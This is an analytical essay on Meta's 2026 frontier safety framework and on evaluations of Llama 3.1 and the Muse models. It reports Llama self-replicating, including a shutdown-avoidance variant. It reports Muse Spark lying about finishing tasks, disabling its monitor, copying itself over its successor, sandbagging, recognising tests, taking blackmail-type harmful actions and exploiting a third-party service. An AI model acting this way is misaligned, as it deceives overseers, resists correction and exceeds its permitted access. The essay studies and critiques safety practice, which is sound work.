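Self-exfiltration means a model moving its own parameters, without permission, to a computer outside its developer's control. Meta lists it with autonomous replication as a way an AI system might break out of an organisation's boundaries, and writes that this would fundamentally undermine people's ability to intervene. Meta therefore accepts that the danger is serious, but says it has not set a threshold because evaluation methods are immature.

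Meta defines loss of control as losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems, but the two outcomes for which it sets thresholds are about evaluating and monitoring them. For example, staff might learn from testing that a model could copy itself to outside servers, and later watch it do so on monitors that work perfectly. If they cannot stop it, they have lost control by Meta's definition, but neither outcome has occurred.

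Monitoring still matters for containment, because people can rarely stop something they have not noticed. A model capable of escaping would often need to evade monitors first, so Meta's existing tests might catch it at that point. But that would be partly luck, and it would not replace a threshold.

The explanation that tests are too immature is also weaker for replication than for some other emerging risks. Black and colleagues tested the component tasks of replication in 2025, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind once had thresholds for it. Yet Meta published nothing as specific for replication as it did for physical autonomy, meaning AI that controls machinery such as drones. For physical autonomy, Meta gave a sample outcome, a sample scenario and an idea for a first test, which is whether a model in a simulator can fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture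 in a house.

Meta considers model autonomy and the theft of a model's parameters when rating chemical and biological risk at the critical level. A model's ability to escape might therefore contribute to a critical rating if the model could also help make a biological weapon, but it would not lead to that rating on its own.

Containment has since become more pressing. In August 2026 Meta reported unexpected autonomous behaviour by its AI during cybersecurity testing, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. Meta says in its framework that serious incidents and near misses can inform its choice of new risks, so it can respond without waiting for its yearly review.

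Meta has also moved far from LeCun's position in how it describes the danger. Meta writes that an AI system might acquire money or computing power as an "instrumental means" of achieving its objectives more effectively. Russell defended this idea against LeCun in 2019, using the example of a coffee-fetching robot.

Gradual loss of oversight may be the hardest of these risks to bring into the framework. Meta describes people relying on AI until they can no longer supervise its output or have lost the skills to step in, and says intervention might become impossible without anyone intending it. But Meta says gradual harms may not meet its four criteria. Better tests won't give this risk a threshold unless Meta also reads those criteria as loosely as it did for the two new outcomes.

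### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta relabelled all three risk levels in 2026. According to the change log, a model at any level can now proceed if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

| Level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development": the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Develop with Mitigations": continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
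| High | "Do not release": the model gives significant help towards a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations": deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Moderate | "Release": no significant help | "Deploy": no substantial contribution |

Both versions of the framework let Meta continue with a risky model if safeguards can reduce the risk enough, although the new labels sound much weaker than the old ones. The 2025 version required Meta to stop developing a critical model only until it had identified adequate safeguards, and to reduce the risk of a high-risk model to moderate. The new version is stricter in one respect, because Meta must now put the safeguards in place and validate them before it continues.

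The 2026 framework is vaguer in other respects. Its table of thresholds lets Meta continue developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't say what is acceptable. A page later, it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, a much clearer standard. Meta also dropped the rules that limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts and access to a high-risk model to a core research team. It now promises heightened access controls without saying who keeps access.

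Meta adds that the tight security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more people to work with the model. If so, development of such a model would have to pause in practice. As written, this is still a firmer commitment than Anthropic's current policy.

Meta's other main change was to replace "uniquely enable", which it defines as being an essential controlling factor in an outcome, with the weaker "substantially contribute". This answers the complaint that a model could be very useful to an attacker without being indispensable. The change log describes the new phrase as the main standard for both high and critical risk, but the change matters more at the critical level, because a high rating in 2025 already required only significant help. A model can now reach the critical level if just continuing to develop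 it could contribute to a disaster.

This is especially relevant to research automation, where the danger arises during development. A model doing the work of Meta's senior engineers would help speed up the training of its successors before anyone outside the company had used it. On a plain reading, that should make the model critical rather than high risk, although Meta leaves the classification to further analysis.

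### Who decides and what the public learns

In 2025 an unnamed leadership team approved releases. Now Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under him assign risk levels, and Wang must also approve deployments. Naming these people makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but Wang also runs the division that builds the models, so he has to judge whether his own division's product is too dangerous to use. Meta's board and an internal governance team provide some oversight, though Meta does not say that either can overrule him on a model's risk level.

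Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model. The reports are to include undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming, and changes to training that might make a model's reasoning harder to interpret. Meta is also to publish a "model spec" describing how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. It will test models against this spec and publish the results. Outsiders should therefore learn something about how Meta's models respond to shutdown, even though no threshold depends on it.

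Meta set no firm deadline for these reports, promising them "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Pogorelec reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) that Meta released the model with a model card and said a full report with additional safety evaluations would come soon, so people could use the model before they could read the full report.

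A more serious gap is that Meta does not promise a public report when only its staff use a model, even though it says loss of control may be about as likely then as after release. Only the authorities are to get summaries, with faster updates if relevant capabilities rise at an unprecedented speed. The public would learn about these risks only when Meta released the model, if at all.

### The closed flagship model

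Meta announced Muse Spark the day after the date on the new framework. It had let anyone download its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark's parameters to itself. At first, the model was available only through Meta's own products and a private preview for selected partners. That made it even more closed than rivals' paid models, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). In July, Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, and it offers Muse Wonder in a similar way.

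The 2026 framework reflects this change. It drops Meta's 2025 statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", and mentions sharing parameters only where consistent with the framework's processes. In April, however, Meta said that it hoped to open-source future versions of Muse Spark, and that its new standards apply to both open and closed models.

It is hard to see how the loss-of-control rules could apply both to models Meta keeps closed and to models whose parameters it releases. Once Meta releases a model's parameters, people can run it on their own computers with no monitoring. Meta would then have lost the ability to monitor the model in operation through its own decision, without the model evading or disabling anything. The company could argue that the rules count a loss of monitoring only when AI causes it, but Meta would be unable to monitor the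 model either way.

Meta promises to test models intended for open release more thoroughly, including by retraining them to find out how capable they could become. This helps estimate what a model might do in other people's hands, but it doesn't ensure that anyone monitors the model after release. For this reason, Meta's statement that loss of control is about equally likely with any type of deployment also looks doubtful. An internal model may have better access to Meta's computers, but Meta can switch it off.

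Kahn's report on the launch mentioned the updated safety framework in one sentence and gave far more space to benchmark scores and the loss of open access. The new framework addresses some of the objections critics raised in February 2025. It covers more than misuse and no longer requires a path to one particular disaster, a requirement Mowshowitz had opposed. It does not resolve his worry about whether safeguards would last after an open release, which will matter again if Meta returns to publishing its best models.

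### Why Meta changed the framework

Meta attributes the additions to its models becoming more capable. Its April announcement said that as models advance, Meta evaluates how they perform with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work. Muse Spark provides some support for this explanation. It was Meta's first model to reason through problems step by step, and it could use software tools and coordinate other AI agents.

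But Meta announced at the same time that Muse Spark was not autonomous enough to pose loss-of-control risks. Kahn adds that Meta acknowledged weaknesses in long agent tasks and coding. By its own account, Meta added the rules before it had a model that needed them. That is good practice, and it weakens the argument that Meta was right to omit the subject in 2025 because its models were not yet dangerous.

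The arrival of better tests explains the content of the new rules more specifically. Meta says it chose the two outcomes because its threat models for them were more mature and measurable, and the 2025 dates of the tests it used fit that account. But better tests don't explain why Meta also wrote about risks it could not yet measure, which it could have done a year earlier.

Legal pressure from California and the EU best explains much of the administrative wording, and could also have influenced the timing. The new leadership may have mattered too. Wang had written about loss of control before joining Meta, and the 2026 framework gave his office the main responsibility for risk. The teams that produced the July report belong to the division he leads, and one of them works on preparedness, red teaming and alignment. People hired for such work would probably want a framework that covered it.

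However, the views of Meta's chief executive did not change. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, described Zuckerberg in October as an "AI accelerationist" and suggested that Meta's progress had ended any hope of AI companies agreeing to slow down. His stance does not contradict the framework, because a company can test for loss of control while racing to build more powerful models. But it makes a general change of heart among Meta's leaders a less convincing explanation for the 2026 additions than new staff, new tests and new laws.

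The move to a closed model probably made the revision easier. Rules about monitoring a model in use are much less awkward for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one whose main product is downloadable parameters. This evidence is only circumstantial. Meta has not linked the two decisions, and it could also have written rules about evaluation for open models.

These explanations are compatible, and nothing public shows which mattered most.

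Meta was still using version 2 in July 2026, and there is no sign of a later version. The October model card for Muse Wonder covers the same three areas of risk. Meta has promised to review and update the framework at least every 12 months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

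## What tests of Meta's own models show

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model Meta had released five months earlier could copy itself. Meta published its 2025 framework two months later, so at least one of the risks the framework left out had already been tested on one of Meta's own models.

### Llama 3.1 and self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on that computer, and did not intervene after that. A trial succeeded only if the model started a copy of itself that worked the same way, kept running and was separate from the original.

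Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10. Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and Llama's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even the low end would support the main claim that the ability existed. Some runs took more than 30 steps, as the model explored the machine, wrote a plan and revised it when something went wrong. This is some evidence against LeCun's claim that language models can't really plan, although their training text contains many descriptions of copying files and starting servers.

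In three trials, Llama failed to identify what replication required. For example, it did not account for a working copy needing its own running language model, and at one point it started a dummy server instead. In another failed trial, one of the systems shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault, which ended the run. Neither model refused the instruction, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may not have trained them to.

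The main objection is that the researchers asked Llama to copy itself, so the experiment measured its ability to do so and is no evidence that it would do so unprompted. The conditions were also easy. The model started in a folder containing all its own files, on a machine with eight powerful chips, and did not have to pay for a computer or break into one. The researchers had earlier seen a compressed version of a model copy itself between two machines on a local network, but they ran the counted trials on a single isolated machine.

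The researchers also reported that the systems could use replication to avoid shutdown. In that test, a person had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the model to replicate before shutting down. The test shows how a criminal could make an AI system harder to remove, but it does not show that Llama resisted being switched off.

The follow-up paper *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models, Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini, on the component skills of replication and found that they could manage only a few. Llama made a local copy of itself despite being a weaker model than o1. Both results could be right, because Pan and colleagues had improved the software around Llama, and making a local copy is probably easier than mastering the full set of skills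 the companies tested.

The researchers chose open-weight models because only those can copy themselves completely. An agent built on a closed model can copy the surrounding software, but the copy still depends on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut it off. Llama's copies didn't depend on Meta's servers because Meta had published the model's parameters. But one more copy of any openly released model adds almost no danger by itself.

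Nobody had shown Llama copying itself without being told to, or keeping its copies running against determined opposition, and the danger would come from a model that did either. But the experiment suggests that replication was concrete enough to test in February 2025, since a university team had already tested a simple version on Meta's own model. A company could have built harder versions of the test from there.

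### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta announced its first safety report under the 2026 framework along with the framework, but the published *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, nearly three weeks after the model's release. Meta judged that Muse Spark would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. It rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower" because it thought the model lacked the necessary combination of abilities and propensities.

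The table compares Muse Spark with the three rival models Meta tested. For MLE-bench and SHADE-Arena, the last column gives the score Meta would treat as a sign of significant ability. For MASK and Agentic Misalignment, it gives the 2026 framework's example limits.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench: medals in machine-learning competitions | 15.8% | 18.6% | 52.0% | 40.7% | 60% |
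| AIRS-Bench: AI research tasks (100 = best published human result) | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 | None given |
| SHADE-Arena: finishing a main task and a hidden one while monitored | 8.8% | 0.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% | At least 40% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% | At most 50% |

MLE-bench uses past competitions from the website Kaggle, and Meta ran 30 of them. A model has up to 24 hours to build and train a machine-learning system, and the score is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal. Muse Spark typically submitted its work after about four hours. AIRS-Bench is closer to real research because the model gets no starting code and must think of an approach, run experiments and improve on the results. Muse Spark and each of its rivals beat the best published human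 result on 5 of the 20 tasks, but Muse Spark did so inconsistently.

Meta found signs that Claude and Gemini had remembered winning solutions to some of the Kaggle competitions, which would exaggerate their lead. OpenAI had reported 23.3% for GPT-5.4 on the same 30 competitions, nearly five points more than Meta measured, and Meta attributed the gap to differences in the software around the model. Better software might also raise Muse Spark's score. But no plausible correction would raise that score from 15.8% to 60%, so the conclusion that Muse Spark could not automate Meta's research is convincing.

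The 60% line itself is less convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored below it, even though Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had crossed the company's lower research threshold. A model could therefore seriously concern its developer well before it reached Meta's line.

To test monitoring, Meta relied heavily on SHADE-Arena. In each of its 26 scenarios, the model is given an ordinary task and a hidden, harmful one, and is told that another AI system is monitoring it. With no monitor, Muse Spark completed the hidden task in 71.9% of runs but both tasks in only 36.2%, often because it abandoned the ordinary task after doing the hidden one. A monitor with access to its actions and answers cut the success rate for both tasks to 8.8%. When the monitor could also read its reasoning, the rate fell below 2%.

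Muse Spark did badly on this test mostly because it struggled to handle multiple tasks at once. GPT-5.4 completed the hidden task in 2.3% of unmonitored runs, and in a related set of tests Meta observed that rival models such as Claude often refused such tasks. Difficulty with multiple tasks is a poor long-term safeguard because developers keep trying to make their models better at handling them. The 60% threshold is also lenient, since a model that completed its hidden task in half of all monitored runs would still fall below it.

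### Which checkpoints Muse Spark reached

In its section on loss of control, Meta did not say outright which of the framework's simple checkpoints Muse Spark had reached, but its results make the answer fairly clear.

Muse Spark did not reach the checkpoint for software work. It solved 42.9% of a set of tasks that take a professional more than an hour, below the roughly 50% Meta was looking for. The framework's checkpoint concerns tasks of two hours or more, so testing on shorter ones was a cautious choice. The model also missed the checkpoint for doing two conflicting tasks at once, because its performance on the main task fell too far.

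The remaining checkpoint is about adapting performance during a test. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches it if its performance on the target tests is "substantially different" from its performance on the controls. Meta told Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but answer general-knowledge questions normally. Its accuracy dropped by about 32 percentage points on the chemistry and biology questions and by less than one point on the general-knowledge questions, so on a plain reading, it reached the checkpoint.

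Meta ran a harder version of this test, in which it also told the model not to reveal the strategy in its reasoning. An automated monitor still caught 91% to 94% of the successful attempts, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of honest cases. That supports the "moderate or lower" rating, because the harder standard requires a model to escape detection consistently. Meta should still have told readers that one of its warning signs had appeared.

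### A score just under the limit

Agentic Misalignment puts a model in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learns that the company is changing direction in a way that conflicts with its assigned goal, or that someone plans to replace it or restrict its autonomy. It has access to sensitive information it could use to stop those plans. The 234 scenarios cover blackmail, corporate espionage and actions that would lead to a person's death. A run counts as harmful only if the model both recognises that an action is harmful and takes it.

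The test deliberately gives the model no ethical way to protect its goal or position. The only harmless option is to accept losing it, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did every time.

Muse Spark scored below Meta's example limit of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42.8% to 52.5%, so Meta could not be confident that the true rate was under the limit. About six more harmful results per 234 scenarios would have put the model over it.

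The limit may not have applied to Muse Spark. Meta applies it once a model reaches certain checkpoints, and gives two examples: completing most two-hour software tasks, and carrying out a malicious task alongside a requested one without doing the requested task worse. Muse Spark had reached neither. It seems to have reached the checkpoint for adapting its performance, which may also count because Meta introduces its two examples with "such as". If the limit did not apply, Muse Spark could have scored 80% without breaching it.

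Meta published the limit in the same month as the result, and its rivals' scores confirm that the example limits were lenient. All four models passed the honesty limit, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was honest only 44.1% of the time. Only Gemini exceeded the limit on harmful actions, by about 1.5 points. Such limits would catch only a model that behaved worse than nearly all its competitors.

Meta's defence was that Muse Spark was then available only as a chatbot in Meta AI and could not act as an agent in the way assumed in the test. This is a good answer for public use, but it is less reassuring about use inside the company, which the framework also covers.

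### Apollo Research's tests

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's tests of about 20 AI models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo tested Muse Spark before release, and Meta included many of the findings in its April report.

When Apollo gave Muse Spark a goal without pressing it to succeed at all costs, the model misrepresented or concealed something in 8% of runs on average. The rate was highest, at 30%, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, where the model falsely claimed to have finished. In another set of scenarios, it lied in 15% of runs because a second AI agent asked it to.

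Apollo then gave Muse Spark much stronger incentives. The model had a goal, and learned from company messages that its developers wanted something else and planned to shut it down. In one version, it could change the settings of the system monitoring it, and it tried to do so at what Meta calls "significant rates". In another, its successor was already running on a server it could reach, and Muse Spark often copied itself there and replaced the successor. Meta gave no figure for either result.

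This is more troubling than the Llama experiment in one respect, because the Fudan researchers told Llama to replicate, whereas Muse Spark copied itself as a means to a different goal it had been given. Russell had predicted this kind of behaviour in his argument with LeCun. But Apollo had made everything the model needed easily available and pushed it hard towards its goal, and there was no realistic monitoring. The result shows what Muse Spark was inclined to do in a very favourable situation, but is much weaker evidence of whether it could escape from a well-guarded one.

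Meta classed the self-copying result as an "emerging" outcome and did not use it in the rating, saying that the methods for testing this were not yet robust enough. This is defensible given how artificial the scenario was, but Agentic Misalignment is similarly artificial, and Meta did treat that test as relevant to the rating. The difference is that the framework has no threshold for autonomous replication, so even a worse result from Apollo would not have counted toward one.

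### A model that recognised its tests

In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The model frequently described Apollo's scenarios as alignment tests and sometimes named Apollo as the likely author. It also gave being tested as a reason to behave well. Apollo warned Meta that this made it hard to tell how far the model's good results reflected its real tendencies.

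A model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave differently. Apollo Research (2026) argued that this problem gets harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding what they have noticed.

Meta had another AI system search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The system found them in 10.9% of samples on average. The rate was about 18% on public tests and about 1% on tests Meta had not published. Meta suggests that the model may have read discussions of the public tests during training, or that Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic.

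Meta then compared runs in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not. It found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations and concluded that there was only limited evidence that awareness changed the model's behaviour. But the 20 include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness, which makes the effect look rarer than it was. Meta's detailed results list nine evaluations, and the effect appeared in a third of them.

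Muse Spark did better in the suspicious runs on all three tests. It more often responded that a question had no answer (82% against 57%), less often invented details about missing images (14% against 32%), and was slightly better at deciding whose instructions to follow. This had little effect on the overall scores because few runs were suspicious. In the first test, suspicion appeared in 8.5% of runs, so the overall score was about 0.085 × 82 + 0.915 × 57 = 59%, two points higher than in the unsuspicious runs alone.

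This calculation counts only the suspicion that Muse Spark stated. Meta acknowledges that it also can't show cause and effect, because a scenario that looks like a test might encourage good behaviour for other reasons. Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being evaluated are more informative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. Meta's comparison is consistent with those results.

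The published results also omit MASK and Agentic Misalignment, the two tests for which the framework gives limits. For capability tests, Meta reported how often the model suspected it was being evaluated without being asked, but only in chemistry and biology, where the highest rate was 2.1%. It gave no rates for the tests of research automation or monitoring. When Meta asked directly whether a task was part of an evaluation, Muse Spark correctly identified 66% of the loss-of-control tasks, about twice the rate for the chemical and biological ones.

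Meta based the rating chiefly on what Muse Spark could not do, and evaluation awareness affects that evidence only if the model was hiding its abilities. There was some sign that it might do so under pressure. Apollo found an underperformance rate of 32% in tests where the model was told how its results would affect its deployment. In Meta's milder version, accuracy on chemical and biological questions fell by two to four points, with a significant drop in two of six question sets.

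Meta checked whether Muse Spark's scores on those questions were suspiciously low for a model of its general ability and found that they were not. It also conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests could not rule this out. Such elaborate deception seems unlikely for Muse Spark, given how openly it discussed being tested and how easily a monitor caught it.

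The evidence about what the model couldn't do is therefore fairly solid, especially for research automation, but the evidence about its propensities is weak. Other developers also have trouble measuring propensities. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra verbalised awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples in September 2026, Apollo Research concluded that its very low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

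### The later Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 3 June 2026, assesses a version of Muse Spark that has several agents work on a problem together and reason for longer. The report gives the same loss-of-control rating as before, even though the honesty score on MASK had fallen from 89.1% to 82.5%. Meta did not retest the threat scenarios for research automation and monitoring. It ruled them out because the public could use the model only through a chat window without tools, but this reasoning again leaves out Meta's own staff.

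A month later, this argument no longer applied to Muse Spark 1.1, because outside developers could connect the model to their own tools and run it as an agent. Meta again rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower", but several measurements had changed.

| Measurement | Muse Spark 1.0, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks taking a professional over an hour | 42.9% | 24 of 42 solved at least once (57%) |
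| AIRS-Bench tasks where it beat the best human result | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Challenges in noticing and overcoming limits in its surroundings | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| SHADE-Arena, both tasks done while a monitor read its reasoning | Below 2% | 6.8% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Muse Spark 1.1 reached the software checkpoint, so Meta ran further tests, as the framework requires. Meta found that the model still could not carry out research reliably over long periods. Its average AIRS-Bench score had risen to 77, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored at least 83. Meta's conclusion again looks sound, although the model went from missing the checkpoint to passing it in less than three months.

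The monitoring results worsened. A success rate of 6.8% is still low, but more than three times the earlier rate under the same kind of monitor. Muse Spark 1.1 also discussed underperforming more often. Under the strongest pressure, a version without refusal training considered the idea in 30.1% of runs, compared with 15.2% for the April model, though the lack of refusal training means the two figures are not fully comparable. The model's accuracy barely changed, so it seems to have usually considered the idea and then answered normally.

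The most striking change is the fall in harmful actions, which came when the test had become directly relevant to how people used the model. Meta said in April that it was working to reduce harm motivated by self-preservation, and that work may well have succeeded. But Muse Spark 1.1 suspected it was being tested in 75% of the Agentic Misalignment runs, and it acted harmfully in 0.3% of those runs, compared with 4.1% of the others.

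The higher rate is less than a tenth of the April figure, so even if it applied to every run, voiced suspicion could not explain most of the improvement. The model may also have learned to recognise this kind of scenario without saying so, which is harder to rule out. The test is public, and training that discourages blackmail in fictional company emails may not carry over to situations that look different.

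Average suspicion of being tested across Meta's alignment tests was 10.9% in April and 27.9% in July. These averages come from different sets of tests, and the July one includes the very high figure for Agentic Misalignment, so comparing them is misleading. On DeceptionBench, which appears in both reports, suspicion fell from 36% to 29%. The July report therefore shows that Muse Spark was highly aware of being tested on Agentic Misalignment, where its behaviour had improved most, but not that it had become more aware in general.

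### The August 2026 incident

Less than a month after that report, a Meta model reportedly exploited a security flaw in a third party's service during a cybersecurity evaluation that Meta was running with the testing company Irregular. According to the AI Incident Database entry *Muse Spark 1.1*, dated 5 August 2026, a misconfigured test environment had given the model unintended access to the internet.

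The model got out because people made a mistake, not because it broke through its barriers. It is also unclear whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own, since a model that finds a vulnerable service during a hacking test may simply treat it as part of the exercise. Even so, containment failed, and Meta still has no threshold for that risk.

It also shows that test scores are a limited guide to what a model can do outside a test. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 had succeeded in less than 1% of attempts on each of two difficult cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Meta had still said that it could not rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards were applied. A real service with an ordinary weakness can be a much easier target than a hard benchmark. The safeguards Meta had designed for its customers also did little to protect a third party that the model reached by accident.
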